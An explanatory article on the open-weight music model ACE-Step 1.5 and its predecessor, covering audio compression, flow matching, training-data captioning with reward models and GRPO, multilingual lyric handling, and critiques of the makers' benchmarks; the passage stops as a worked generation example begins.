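# ACE-Step 1.5, the open-source music generation model of February 2026

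## How AI models make songs, and what open models could do by early 2025

ACE-Step 1.5 is an AI model that runs on home computers and turns a written description and lyrics into a complete song, with singing and accompaniment. The music-software company ACE Studio and the Chinese AI laboratory StepFun released its code and trained parameters in January and February 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. The first version of ACE-Step came out in May 2025.

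### Sound as numbers

A digital recording stores the height of a sound wave at short, regular intervals. ACE-Step 1.5 works with 48,000 of these samples a second for each channel, so a four-minute stereo song contains about 23 million. Much of this data is redundant because each sample is largely predictable from its neighbours. Current song models therefore compress the sound and generate songs in that compressed form.

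An autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together, does the compressing. The encoder turns a recording into a much smaller array of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder turns the latent back into sound. Training adjusts both networks until the output resembles the original recording. Music models mostly use a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose training also keeps the latents close together, so a slightly wrong latent still decodes to plausible sound.

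The autoencoder in *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) turns each second of stereo audio into 25 frames of 64 numbers. The reported compression of 1,920 times is the ratio of 48,000 time points to 25 frames. It reduces the count of numbers by a factor of only sixty, from 96,000 to 1,600. The shorter sequence matters more than the smaller count, because the networks that generate music need much more computation as the sequence gets longer.

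An older method compresses a spectrogram, a chart with time along one axis and frequency along the other, in which each cell holds the energy at that frequency and moment. A mel-spectrogram spaces the frequencies roughly as the ear does, finely among low notes and coarsely among high ones. The chart is compact but leaves out phase, the position of each wave in its cycle, so a separate network called a vocoder has to estimate the phase when turning the chart back into sound. The first ACE-Step used this method. Gong and colleagues fault the format for losing phase and for having too little resolution on sharp attacks such as bass plucks and drum hits.

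### Flow matching on a ten-second clip

Diffusion models generate latents by removing noise in steps. Both versions of ACE-Step use a variant called flow matching.

Take ten seconds of a recording. At 25 frames of 64 numbers a second, its latent holds 16,000 numbers; call the whole array $x_0$. In training, the computer draws an array $z$ of the same size, full of random noise, picks a noise level $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

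$$x = (1-\sigma)\,x_0 + \sigma z$$

The network receives the mixture, the noise level, the description and the lyrics. *ACE-Step* (Gong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines the network's target as $z - x_0$, the direction from the clip to the noise. The training program measures how far the output is from the target and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many millions of times, each time with a different clip, noise and $\sigma$.

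To generate music, the program starts with an array of pure noise, at $\sigma = 1$. The network outputs a direction, and the program moves the array a small step against it, lowers $\sigma$ by the step size and runs the network again. Suppose one of the array's 16,000 numbers is 0.2 when $\sigma$ is 0.5, and the network's output for it is −1.2. A step down to $\sigma = 0.25$ gives 0.2 − 0.25 × (−1.2) = 0.5. If the output stays the same, a second step of that size brings $\sigma$ to 0 and the number to 0.8, its value in the finished latent. The decoder then turns the array into ten seconds of new sound.

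Generation takes more than one step, even though every training path is a straight line. A very noisy mixture is compatible with many clips, and the network's best answer is an average of the directions to all of them. A single step lands on that average, which is a blur. As the noise falls, fewer clips remain possible and the direction becomes more precise. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction, describes what the network has learned as a velocity field, which gives the direction and speed to move for any array at any noise level.

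In classic diffusion, unlike flow matching, the network predicts the noise in the mixture, and the resulting paths are curved. The straighter paths of flow matching typically need fewer runs of the network for an accurate sample, according to *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a physics text that uses the same family of methods. The network is usually a diffusion transformer (DiT), which processes all the frames of a song together at every step.

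Such a model often follows its prompt only loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance (CFG), and it begins in training. Ning, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffRhythm*, blanked out the lyrics in 20% of the training examples and, independently, the style prompt in 20%, so that their network learned to work with and without them. When generating, the program runs the network twice at each step and exaggerates the difference:

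$$v = v_{\text{without}} + s\,(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}})$$

At $s = 1$ the prompt has its ordinary weight. DiffRhythm uses $s = 4$, so if the network outputs 0.2 for some number without the prompt and 0.5 with it, the program uses 1.4. Each step needs both outputs, so DiffRhythm's 32 steps take 64 runs of the network.

### Audio as a string of symbols

Other song models generate music the way chatbots generate text. Their autoencoder rounds each frame of sound to an entry in a fixed list, which turns the music into a string of symbols, or tokens. A language model then continues the string by computing a probability for each possible next token, based on everything so far. The program draws one token using these probabilities, appends it and repeats.

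*YuE* (2025) describes an open model of the same name from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the research collective M-A-P. The model divides sound into 50 frames a second, and for each frame a first language model produces one token for the voice and one for the accompaniment. A smaller language model then adds seven finer codes to each token. For the ten-second clip, the first model produces 1,000 tokens and the second 7,000, whereas DiffRhythm takes 32 steps over the whole clip at once. *SongBloom* (2025), a paper on a rival open model, also cites YuE's two language models and very long token sequence when comparing speeds.

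Generating a song one token at a time is slow and lets errors spread, because a badly chosen token stays in the string and everything later builds on it. Diffusion is faster and tends to sound better, but Gong and colleagues (2025) say it needs special measures to keep a long song coherent. ACE-Step 1.5 uses both methods, with a language model to plan the song and a diffusion transformer (DiT) to render the sound.

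### Memory, add-ons and the word "open"

A network's parameters are the numbers set during training. The DiT of ACE-Step 1.5 has about 2 billion. For a model to run at a useful speed, its parameters have to fit in the graphics card's own memory (VRAM), with room left for intermediate results. In the common format of two bytes per parameter, 2 billion parameters take up 4 GB, and the 7 billion of the larger YuE model take up 14 GB. For a home user, VRAM often matters more than the card's speed, because a card with too little memory may be unable to generate the song at all, rather than just taking longer.

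Retraining a whole model on one's own recordings takes far more memory than running it. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces the memory needed by freezing the model and training a small correction. For example, a layer might multiply its input by a table of 2,048 × 2,048 numbers, about 4.2 million. LoRA can add to that table the product of two thin tables, 2,048 × 16 and 16 × 2,048, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 1.6% as many. The result is a small file that others can load on top of the same model to get, for instance, the sound of a particular genre.

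Suno and Udio, the best-known song generators, are hosted services. Users send prompts through a website or an app to a model on the company's computers, and the company can change the model or the terms at any time. For example, in the autumn of 2025 Udio settled a lawsuit with Universal Music Group, announced a new business model and gave users 48 hours to download the songs they had made.

A model has open weights if anyone can download and run its parameters, within the terms of its licence. "Open source" should also mean that outsiders can inspect and rebuild the model, as they can with open-source software, and for that they would need the training code and training data. Model makers use the term loosely. Ning and colleagues published DiffRhythm's weights, training code and data-processing pipeline, which is more than is usual in this field, but their list of releases does not include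 the roughly one million songs used to train it. YuE's weights came out under the Apache 2.0 licence, and heise online's *Open source music generator "YuE" creates songs offline from song lyrics* says commercial use is free if the user credits M-A-P.

### The field in early 2025

Suno opened to the general public in December 2023 and Udio in April 2024. Neither company explained in any detail how its model worked. Both models made better music than any model a person could download. The best independent evidence for this is an ETH Zurich study, *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025), in which more than 2,500 people compared pairs of clips from 12 models. Suno v3.5 ranked first for preference, followed by Suno v3 and Udio, and all three beat the human-made reference tracks. The best open model was Meta's MusicGen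 Large. Based on the study's scores, Suno v3.5 would win about three out of four comparisons against it.

The clips were instrumental and ten seconds long, though, so the study does not cover singing or the structure of a whole song. It also used models from mid-2024, before YuE and DiffRhythm existed.

Suno released v4 in November 2024. The reviewer in Tom's Guide's *Suno v4 is out and this AI music generator is even better* found its songs "indistinguishable from human performances". The Decoder's *Suno upgrades its AI music generator to version 4 with new features* reports a more mixed response from paying users, with clearer lyrics but complaints about cymbals, reverb and weak volume on rock tracks. Open models were slow to catch up. As late as October 2025, *DiffRhythm 2* (2025) reported that its model was clearly behind the later Suno v4.5 in musicality.

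YuE, released on 28 January 2025, was the first open model to approach these services on full songs, and it could produce up to five minutes of music. When its makers put all the lyrics at the start, the lyrics had less influence on the music after about 3,000 tokens and none after 6,000. So they cut each song into sections, 14 on average, and placed each section's lyrics directly before its audio. In January 2025 they had 40 researchers, none of them involved in the training, compare songs blind. YuE came out level with Udio and behind Suno v4. *YuE* acknowledges that the sound quality was poor. The tokens describe audio at only 16,000 samples a second, which leaves out everything above 8,000 hertz, so a final network has to generate the higher frequencies.

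Measurements of how well YuE followed lyrics vary. In its makers' listening tests, it had the highest preference rate for lyrics in Japanese, 70% against Suno's 60%, but trailed Suno in Chinese (60% to 73%) and Korean (55% to 75%). *DiffRhythm+* (2025), from a competing project, reports a phoneme error rate of 15.14% for YuE, almost as low as that of the paper's own model. But in the 2025 tests by Gong and colleagues, YuE was among the weakest on lyrics, even though their abstract says that models of its kind excel at them. Gong and colleagues think YuE scored below its published results because they used only text prompts, while YuE's makers had also supplied a reference recording. If they are right, YuE followed lyrics more reliably when it had a recording to imitate.

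Generating thirty seconds of music took around 360 seconds on an RTX 4090, then the fastest graphics card most home users could buy, according to developers' figures reported by heise online. At that rate, one minute of music would have taken about twelve minutes. The developers recommended at least 80 GB of VRAM for whole songs, but a card with 24 GB, like the 4090, was enough for a verse and a chorus.

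DiffRhythm, from Northwestern Polytechnical University in China, followed in March 2025 and could generate a song of 4 minutes 45 seconds in about ten seconds. The makers' figures imply nearly thirty times playback speed, but Gong and colleagues measured ten times on the same type of card. This was still about 120 times as fast as YuE. The singing was also intelligible. A speech recogniser got 18% of the phonemes wrong in the full-length songs, compared with 16% in real recordings. This clarity depended on a start time for every line of the lyrics, which the program used to place the words in the latent. Without the start times, the singing was so unclear that Ning and colleagues could not measure an error rate.

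DiffRhythm had a reputation for losing coherence over a full song, but the evidence for this is weaker than one would expect. Gong and colleagues say that diffusion models like it often lack long-range coherence, and it scored low on their automatic test of musicality, but the version they tested makes songs of only 95 seconds. In listening tests by DiffRhythm's developers, the short version scored 4.14 out of 5 for musicality and the long version 4.02. A language model they used for comparison scored 4.27, which they took as a sign that DiffRhythm's long-term consistency and melody could be better. These results fit the reputation, though the differences are small.

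Users had to set a song's style with a short audio clip and could not type a description such as "slow jazz with a female singer". DiffRhythm's developers had also not yet explored changing one passage of a finished song while keeping the rest.

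## May 2025: the first ACE-Step

ACE-Step, released on 6 May 2025, lifted both restrictions. Users could type a description of the style and regenerate one passage of a finished song while keeping the rest. They also did not have to supply a start time for each line of lyrics.

### ACE Studio and StepFun

ACE Studio is a music program, and people also use the name for the company behind it, Timedomain (时域科技). The company dates from 2018 and has worked on AI singing from the start, according to DoNews' *反超Suno，“中国黑马”登顶全球AI音乐榜*. Its founders were Sean Zhao, a former game developer at Tencent; Joe Guo, now the chief executive; and the songwriter Conger Sheng. In MuseHub's *Developer Spotlight*, Zhao recalls that their first singing engine was a simple concatenative one, which joined short recordings of a voice. The results were not great at first, but users still made impressive songs with it.

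The company then had a hit with a phone app of virtual singers. 硅星人's *融了4000万美金的AI音乐产品，做出的歌到底啥样？* (2026) reports over a million users in total and a daily peak of about 200,000. In October 2022 the company suspended the app, citing circumstances beyond its control. 量子位's *全球AI音乐榜第一易主！中国黑马首次上榜就干翻Suno* (2026) attributes this to unspecified outside pressure and says the team then turned the app into the desktop program ACE Studio. But Moegirlpedia's *ACE Studio*, an article in a fan-written encyclopedia, dates the start of the desktop program's public test to July 2022, three months before the app was suspended.

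The desktop program was for people who write their own music. A user entered notes and lyrics, and the program sang them, so a producer could make a demo without hiring a singer. Walden (2026) recalls in *ACE Studio 2* that the version he saw in 2024 mostly did this remarkably well. The company began charging in October 2023, and early on its income once fell to a few hundred dollars a day.

Suno, meanwhile, was making whole songs from a single sentence. Guo has said his biggest regret is that the company did not start earlier on a music foundation model, a general model that can be adapted to many tasks. The company began work on one in March 2025. In *AI 每天生产 1000 万首新歌，Spotify 等平台最终会消亡*, 祝 (2026) asked him why it could not build on someone else's model, as many AI products do. Guo answered that the owners of the good music models did not let other companies' software use them, and that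 no open model was mature.

StepFun supplied the computing power and storage. Gong and colleagues say in their acknowledgements that ACE-Step would not have been possible without this help, and they describe the project as led jointly by the two companies. However, all five authors worked at ACE Studio, so StepFun seems to have contributed mainly resources, though it also organised the listening test.

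The stated aim was a "Stable Diffusion moment" for music, a reference to the 2022 image model whose open weights let thousands of people build tools and add-ons. A promotional profile of Zhao on the website Indie Hackers (2025) credits him with pushing for an open release. According to the profile, the company's own program makes limited use of ACE-Step, most directly in the feature that writes an accompaniment for a sung melody.

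### A spectrogram treated as a picture

The model has 3.5 billion parameters. Gong and colleagues adapted its design from Sana, an image generator. They could do this because a mel-spectrogram is in effect a picture of sound.

The autoencoder shrinks this picture eightfold in both time and frequency. The team first tried 32-fold, but the sound became unacceptably poor. With eightfold compression, each second of music takes about 10.8 frames and a four-minute song takes 2,584, the longest sequence the DiT handled in training. YuE's first language model needs 24,000 tokens for a song of that length. A ready-made vocoder from Fish Audio turns the decoded spectrogram into sound.

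The DiT saves further work by using linear attention. In an ordinary transformer layer, the network computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for each frame. The output for a frame is a weighted average of the values of all frames, and each weight depends on how well that frame's query matches the other frame's key. For 2,584 frames this takes about 6.7 million weights, and a song twice as long takes four times as many. Linear attention uses weights of the form $\phi(q_i)\cdot\phi(k_j)$, where $\phi$ is a simple function, so that the output can be written as

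$$o_i = \frac{\phi(q_i)^{\top}\sum_j \phi(k_j)\,v_j^{\top}}{\phi(q_i)^{\top}\sum_j \phi(k_j)}$$

The two sums are the same for every frame $i$, so the program computes them once and reuses them. As a result, a song twice as long takes only twice the work.

### Getting the words right

Getting the model to sing the right words at the right time was harder. Gong and colleagues think diffusion models learn broad features, such as melody and song form, before fine ones, such as vocal nuances. In their view, a model without extra guidance can settle on vocal details too early and then skip or misplace words.

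They took the guidance from two existing networks. MERT had learned from recordings of music and mHuBERT from speech in many languages, and both turn a recording into numbers that reflect its content more than its exact waveform. During training, the program ran each original recording through both networks. It then compared the results, $m$ and $u$, with the output $h$ of the eighth of the DiT's 24 layers, after bringing all three to the same length. The difference became a penalty:

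$$L_{\text{align}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-\cos(h,m)) + (1-\cos(h,u))\big]$$

The cosine is 1 when two arrays point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For example, cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 give a penalty of 0.3. Training minimised the sum of this penalty and the ordinary flow-matching error. Generating a song requires neither MERT nor mHuBERT.

When the team trained models without the penalty, the singing matched the lyrics far worse, and dropping the penalty during the later fine-tuning also did harm. The paper gives no numbers for these results. However, the speech network's influence tended to suppress the instruments, so the team cut its weight to 0.01 for the last 100,000 steps.

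The training set contained about 1.8 million pieces, or 100,000 hours of music, in 19 languages, mostly English. The team removed low-quality recordings and live performances. A speech recogniser transcribed the vocals, and a program matched the transcripts by sound to entries in lyric databases. Another AI model wrote the descriptions of style and mood.

Training took 460,000 steps on the whole collection and 240,000 on the best 20,000 hours. These steps took about 11 days on 120 A100s, Nvidia's data-centre graphics cards, after five days of training for the autoencoder. Such short runs make it plausible that a project begun in March released a model in early May. The team had no automatic way to follow progress, so they listened to samples every 2,000 steps. They admit that without an automatic measure it was hard to notice overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely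 and gets worse at anything new.

In the main training phase, the model also received a numerical profile of the singer's voice, which would let users imitate a particular singer. The team left this profile out of the fine-tuning so that the text description would have more influence on the style. The abstract advertises voice cloning, but the team reports that omitting the profile made precise cloning worse.

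### Speed and memory

Gong and colleagues advertise that ACE-Step generates four minutes of music in 20 seconds on an A100 GPU. According to the speed table in their documentation, this figure is for 60 denoising steps. With 27 steps, the same GPU takes about nine seconds. The table below gives speeds as multiples of playback speed, with the time for a four-minute song in brackets.

| Hardware | 27 steps | 60 steps |
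|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 34.5 (7 s) | 15.6 (15 s) |
| A100 | 27.3 (9 s) | 12.3 (20 s) |
| RTX 3090 | 12.8 (19 s) | 6.5 (37 s) |
| MacBook M2 Max | 2.3 (106 s) | 1.0 (233 s) |

A home user with an RTX 4090 thus got songs faster than someone renting an A100. Even the laptop kept up with playback.

At 60 steps on the RTX 4090, ACE-Step was about 1.6 times as fast as DiffRhythm, although it has 3.5 times as many parameters. The team credits linear attention and careful programming. ACE-Step was also 188 times as fast as YuE, but in the abstract the team claims only a fifteenfold advantage over models of YuE's type. ACE-Step generates music at close to 15 times playback speed on that card, so the team may have mixed up the two figures.

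At two bytes each, the parameters alone take up 7 GB. Four days after the release, the team published an update that cut peak VRAM use to 8 GB, which many ordinary gaming cards have. It did this partly by keeping parameters in the computer's main memory until the graphics card uses them. By then ACE-Step also worked inside ComfyUI, a popular program for running image models at home. The licence was Apache 2.0, the same as YuE's.

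### Editing and add-ons

The program can regenerate one passage of a song, which its makers call repainting. It adds noise to that passage and removes it under a new description or new lyrics, while keeping the rest of the song fixed. Another function changes a few words of the lyrics and keeps the melody, voice and accompaniment. It works only on short stretches, because longer changes distort the sound, but users can make several edits in a row. Neither function needed separate training. Gong and colleagues list unnatural transitions in repainted and extended songs among the model's faults.

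The team also trained LoRA add-ons to show what others could build. One sings lyrics without accompaniment, so a songwriter can quickly hear how a line sounds. Another makes instrument loops and sound effects. A third, trained on rap, improves the pronunciation of Chinese. Chinese rap was among the original model's weakest styles.

### How good it was

In the blind listening test, 32 people rated songs by ACE-Step and three commercial models on a five-point scale. Seven were music professionals, seven were enthusiasts and 18 were general listeners. With the ratings converted to a scale of 0 to 100, ACE-Step scored about 85 for emotional expression, 82 for innovativeness, 80 for sound quality and 78 for musicality. Suno v3 scored between 70 and 75 and Hailuo between 65 and 72. Udio v1 stayed below 15 in every category.

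These results probably overstate ACE-Step's quality. Suno v3 was two versions behind by then, and the test included no other open model. The test's organiser was also a partner in the project. Udio's score is hard to believe, given its high rank in the ETH Zurich study of instrumental clips. Converting the ratings to a 100-point scale may have stretched the differences. Gong and colleagues make a more modest claim elsewhere in the paper, citing user feedback that puts ACE-Step between Suno v3 and v3.5. That would still have been a good result for a free model, although Suno v4 had been out for six months.

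The automatic tests, on 20 prompts in English and Chinese, support the modest reading. ACE-Step came third for matching the requested style, behind Udio v1 and Hailuo, and scored in the middle to upper range for sound and production quality. SongEval, a program trained on people's ratings of songs, gave it the best musicality scores of the open models, but Suno v3 was ahead on coherence. ACE-Step did well on lyrics, beating Suno v3 and Udio v1. Lyrics were scored by a speech recogniser's confidence that the words sung matched the lyrics, which, according to the paper, may favour songs with few instruments.

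### What its makers found wanting

The team knew before publication that the autoencoder was a weak point. They compressed and rebuilt 20 real songs with their own autoencoder and with DiffRhythm's, which works directly on the waveform. On one measure of distance from the originals, where lower is better, theirs scored 49.4 and DiffRhythm's 22.3. They had tried waveform autoencoders, but the generated voices persistently had high-pitched artefacts, and time was short. The vocoder limited the sound further because it works at 32,000 samples a second, so it cannot reproduce anything above 16,000 hertz.

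Results also varied a lot between attempts, which Gong and colleagues call "gacha-style", after games that sell random prizes. The outcome depended heavily on the initial random noise and the requested length, so a user might have to generate several songs to get a good one. The voices sounded coarse. According to the model card, rare instruments may come out wrong and only about ten of the 19 languages work well. Songs longer than five minutes may also lose their structure, which is unsurprising since the model was trained on at most four minutes.

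In 2026, Gong and colleagues called the first version mainly a proof of concept. Besides the lost phase and the blurred attacks of bass and drums, they wrote that it did not follow descriptions closely enough for professional work. It also could not split a finished song into separate tracks or make a cover version that kept the melody but changed the style. The 2025 paper describes an add-on that generates a new instrumental part to fit an existing recording, but the add-on cannot remove a part, such as the drums, from a mix.

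The first version's lyric alignment also looked worse in hindsight. In the makers' 2026 comparison, it scored 0.9, against 26.3 for ACE-Step 1.5 and 34.2 for Suno v5. The scores come from the makers' own model and have no natural unit, but the gap is large. YuE had the same problem and scored even lower, at −4.6.

In the 2025 paper, the team planned to fix most of these faults with far more training data, a waveform autoencoder, reinforcement learning to reward more musical results, and editing functions that the model would learn during training. Version 1.5 was on the project's public roadmap within days of the first release.

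## How 27 million music samples were labelled, and how the model learned 50 languages

The first ACE-Step learned from about 1.8 million pieces of music. For version 1.5, Gong and colleagues used 27 million samples, about fifteen times as many. They do not name the source of the recordings or give their total length, and a sample may be shorter than a whole song.

A song model learns from pairs of text and sound, so every sample needed a description, and every sample with singing also needed its lyrics. If a caption mentions a piano but the recording has a harpsichord, training pushes the model slightly towards producing a harpsichord when a user asks for a piano. Labelling 27 million samples by hand, at two minutes each, would take one person about 450 years of full-time work, so the team built AI models to do it.

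### From Gemini to a captioner and a transcriber

Gong and colleagues first used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general AI model from Google that accepts sound as well as text, to label 5 million samples. They say they chose it for its reasoning and "minimal inherent bias", but they don't report checking its labels against human ones.

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from Alibaba that also accepts sound, to produce Gemini's text when given the matching recording. This produced two specialist models. The captioner writes a paragraph about the style, instruments, mood and how the arrangement develops. The transcriber identifies the language and writes out the lyrics under section tags. ACE-Step's model card for the transcriber lists tags such as "Verse 1", "Pre-Chorus" and "Guitar Interlude". Users of ACE-Step 1.5 put the same kind of tags into their lyrics, and the song model presumably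 learned what they mean from these transcripts.

Gong and colleagues do not give the size of the Qwen model. A user who asked about it in *Please add a LICENSE file to the weights repo* pointed out that the 7-billion-parameter version allows commercial use and the 3-billion one does not. Gong and colleagues almost certainly used the larger one, because Side-Step's *ACE-Step Captioner GGUF*, a compressed copy of the captioner from the developers of a training toolkit, takes up 4.7 GB without the part that processes audio. At roughly four bits per parameter, a 3-billion-parameter model would need only about 1.5 GB.

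A model of this size takes little compute to run. In Side-Step's measurements, captioning a one-minute clip took about 1.5 seconds on an RTX 4070 Ti Super, a gaming card. At that rate, 27 million such clips would take one card about 470 days, or 120 cards about four days.

ACE-Step claims on the captioner's model card that the captioner describes music more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but gives no figures. A model can become more accurate than the one that labelled its training data, because fine-tuning on millions of examples averages out random errors in the labels. But it would still learn consistent errors, for example if Gemini always mistook mandolins for guitars.

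The transcripts carry a similar risk. For the first version, the team matched its transcripts to lyric databases, which could correct misheard words. Gong and colleagues mention no such step for version 1.5. The *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) describes a more cautious process for a later song model. The developers separated the voice from the instruments before transcribing it, used one speech recogniser for Chinese and English and another for other languages, and left a song out of lyric labelling if they were unsure of its language.

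### Training a judge with false captions

To improve the captioner, the team needed a reward model, which scores how well a caption matches a recording. Training one requires both right and wrong captions, so the team made 4 million contrastive pairs by altering existing captions. They either reworded a caption without changing its meaning or changed a fact, such as an instrument or a mood, while keeping most of the wording.

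The original caption below is the opening of a sample on ACE-Step's captioner card. The other two are made up to show the method.

| Version | Caption |
|---|---|
| Original | A melancholic indie folk track featuring fingerpicked acoustic guitar as the primary instrument |
| Reworded, still true | Gloomy indie folk built around a finger-plucked acoustic guitar |
| Instrument swapped, now false | A melancholic indie folk track featuring fingerpicked mandolin as the primary instrument |

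The false caption keeps eleven of the original's thirteen words, while the reworded one keeps only five. Scoring the captions by their wording alone would therefore rank the false one higher. To rank such pairs correctly, the reward model has to connect the word "guitar" with the sound of a guitar.

Gong and colleagues do not give their training formula. The usual one for such pairs is

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{true}}-r_{\text{false}})}}$$

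where $r$ is the score the model gives each caption. If the true caption scores one point higher, the penalty is 0.31. If the false one scores one point higher, it is 1.31. Training adjusts the network to lower the penalty over all pairs.

This method treats the original caption as correct. If Gemini had mistaken a mandolin for a guitar in this recording, the caption with the swapped instrument would be the correct one, and the reward model would learn to score it lower. Some errors of this kind do little harm among 4 million pairs, but a consistent error would teach the reward model the same mistake the captioner had already learned.

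### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

The team then used reinforcement learning to train the captioner to write higher-scoring captions. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 to improve mathematical reasoning in language models.

For each recording, the captioner writes a group of different captions, and the reward model scores them all. The program then compares each score $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

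$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four captions score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, their mean is 0.6 and their standard deviation is about 0.25, so their values of $A$ are about 1.2, 0.4, 0 and −1.6. The program makes the words of the first two captions more likely and those of the last less likely. The third caption has no effect because its score equals the mean.

GRPO compares scores only within one recording because some music is harder to describe. A score of 0.6 may be good for a dense electronic piece but poor for a piano solo. Older methods train a second network to estimate the expected score, while GRPO uses the group's average instead.

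Large updates can ruin a model, so GRPO limits them. If $\rho$ is the new probability of a word divided by its probability before the update, the program maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, it gains nothing more once a word in a good caption has become 1.2 times as likely. Standard GRPO also penalizes drifting too far from the original model.

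The captioner can still learn to write captions that score well but don't match the recording. In the last stage, the improved models labelled all 27 million samples, and the team discarded those that the same reward models scored low. This filter should catch errors that the reward models can detect, but it is unlikely to catch mistakes that the captioner learned from them. A separately trained filter, or a few thousand captions checked by musicians, would have been a better safeguard. The team later also used its own reward models to score finished songs.

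Gong and colleagues say in their abstract that their reinforcement learning avoids the biases of external reward models. That claim applies only to the training of the song model, because the captioner that produced the text it learned from was trained with such reward models.

### Turning long captions into short requests

Gong and colleagues blame poorly matched captions for some of the first version's unstable results. Accurate captions are long, which created a different problem. The sample on the captioner's model card has more than 70 words and describes the song from its sparse opening to a key change in the bridge. A user may type only "sad folk song", and a model trained solely on long captions would have had no examples of such short prompts.

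The team used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a text-only language model, to rewrite captions in many forms, from a single style keyword to a short summary. A caption could become "indie folk" or "a quiet acoustic song that builds up". The recording stays the same, so the song model learns that a brief request can match many recordings.

Gong writes in *ACE-Step 1.5 Ultimate Guide (Must Read)* that the format of a request now makes little difference, and that single words, comma-separated tags and full sentences all work. He still recommends "sad piano ballad with female breathy vocal" over "a sad song". The rewriting makes a vague request usable, but the model has to fill in what the user left out, so the result depends more on chance. Gong also lists annotation bias as one reason a song may not match what the user had in mind.

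### Three training phases

The song model's training had three phases. In the first, it learned the general sound of music and singing from about 20 million pairs of text and music.

The second phase used 17 million samples to teach the model to edit. The team kept the better half of its samples and added 6 million stems, which are single parts of a song, such as the vocals or the drums. A model needs examples of drums on their own to learn to extract them from a mix. The team also used isolated voices and instruments to teach the model to imitate a reference recording. For this, the team joined the pieces together and cut them into 30-second windows, repeating short ones to fill the time.

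In the last phase, the team fine-tuned the model on 2 million samples with high reward scores. They picked these within groups so that the most common kinds of music would not dominate. If captions of pop songs tend to score higher than captions of free jazz, for example, a single overall ranking would fill the set with pop. However, this method could not fill gaps in the collection. Gong warns that results may be unstable at extreme tempos, such as 30 or 280 beats per minute, because the model had less training data for them.

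The published sizes do not quite add up. Gong and colleagues say the three phases drew on over 27 million samples, yet the largest phase used 20 million. The filter may have removed the other 7 million or so. But then the second phase, which combined the better half of the 20 million with 6 million stems, would have had 16 million samples instead of the published 17 million. The numbers fit slightly better if the 27 million already include the stems. That leaves 21 million ordinary recordings, and half of those plus the stems makes 16.5 million. In that case, the filter removed far fewer samples than "aggressively discarded" suggests.

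The phases partly explain the different forms of the model that Gong and colleagues released. Their documentation lists the base form as pre-trained only, but this form can extract single tracks, so it must have gone through the second phase too. The SFT form adds the final fine-tuning and gives up track extraction for better sound.

### Half of the lyrics in Roman letters

The Chinese characters 情 ("feeling") and 擎 ("to hold up") are both pronounced *qing*, but their written forms don't show that they share a sound. 情 is common in love songs, while 擎 is rare in lyrics, so a model given only characters has to learn the sound of 擎 from very few examples.

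During training, the program converted a randomly chosen half of the lyrics in non-Roman scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai, into a phonetic spelling in Roman letters. Different Chinese characters pronounced "qing" all became "qing". The singing is the same whichever spelling the model receives, so training should give a character and its Roman form similar representations. A rare character then benefits from every other "qing" in the collection. Languages can share sounds in the same way. The word for love is *ai* in both Mandarin (爱) and Japanese (愛).

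The other half of the lyrics stayed in their original script, which most users type in. The method also needs no new symbols. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026), a study of how ACE-Step 1.5 represents artists, describes the part that processes lyrics as an eight-layer transformer built on the token embeddings of Qwen3, a multilingual language model. Qwen3's vocabulary already covers Roman letters and Chinese characters.

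Gong and colleagues report a significant improvement in the pronunciation of rare tokens, but they give no figures and don't compare the model with one trained without the conversion. They also don't say how they handled ambiguous words. For example, Japanese singers may pronounce 明日 ("tomorrow") as *ashita* or *asu*, and a program given only the text has no reliable way to choose between them.

### The evidence for 50 languages

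Gong and colleagues claim "strict adherence to prompts across 50+ languages" in their abstract. ACE-Step's published code accepts exactly 50 language codes, plus "unknown". These include Cantonese, Icelandic and Haitian Creole, as well as Latin and Sanskrit, which presumably have few modern songs to learn from. ACE-Step names 26 languages on the transcriber's model card but gives no error rates. These lists show which languages a user can select, but not how well the model sings in them.

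The paper's test set contains only Chinese and English, so the model's lyric score applies only to those two languages. Gong and colleagues also do not say how much music they had in each language. The first version's documentation disclosed more about which languages worked well.

There is little outside evidence of how well the model handles each language. *Multilingual AI covers*, a blog post, reports a listening test of roughly 200 songs in 12 languages. It ranks English, Mandarin, Japanese and Spanish highest. Korean, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi were good apart from small faults, such as French nasal vowels at high tempos. The post rates eight more languages, including Russian, Arabic, Thai and Vietnamese, as fit only for drafts. That makes 18 languages, so at least six of the verdicts must rest on something other than the test. The post also describes a separate phonetic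 model for each language, which does not match the single lyric encoder in ACE-Step 1.5.

The order is still believable, since the languages at the top probably have the most recorded music. The author also found that Spanish came out badly when respelled for English readers, as in "koh-mo es-tahs". This fits the training method. Spanish already uses Roman letters, so the program never converted it, and the model had no reason to learn such spellings.

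The model makes mistakes even in well-covered languages. On its Hugging Face page, the user boy123QWE asked for help with what seem to be skipped words, in a post titled *How is everyone resolving the issue of dropped characters?* The word "characters" suggests that the lyrics were Chinese.

A better and fairly simple test would be to measure phoneme errors in ACE-Step 1.5's singing, as DiffRhythm's developers did for their model, in every language with a good speech recogniser. Until then, the claim is well supported for English and Chinese and plausible for perhaps eight other languages. Neither the blog post's author nor the model's makers offer any evidence of quality for the 32 languages that the post does not rank.

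## How ACE-Step 1.5 turns a request into a song

Gong's guide to the model includes a complete example request for a Chinese ballad. The caption is "female vocal, piano ballad, emotional, intimate atmosphere, strings, building to powerful chorus". The lyrics start with a piano intro and end with a fade-out. Suppose a user enters both and asks for a four-minute song.

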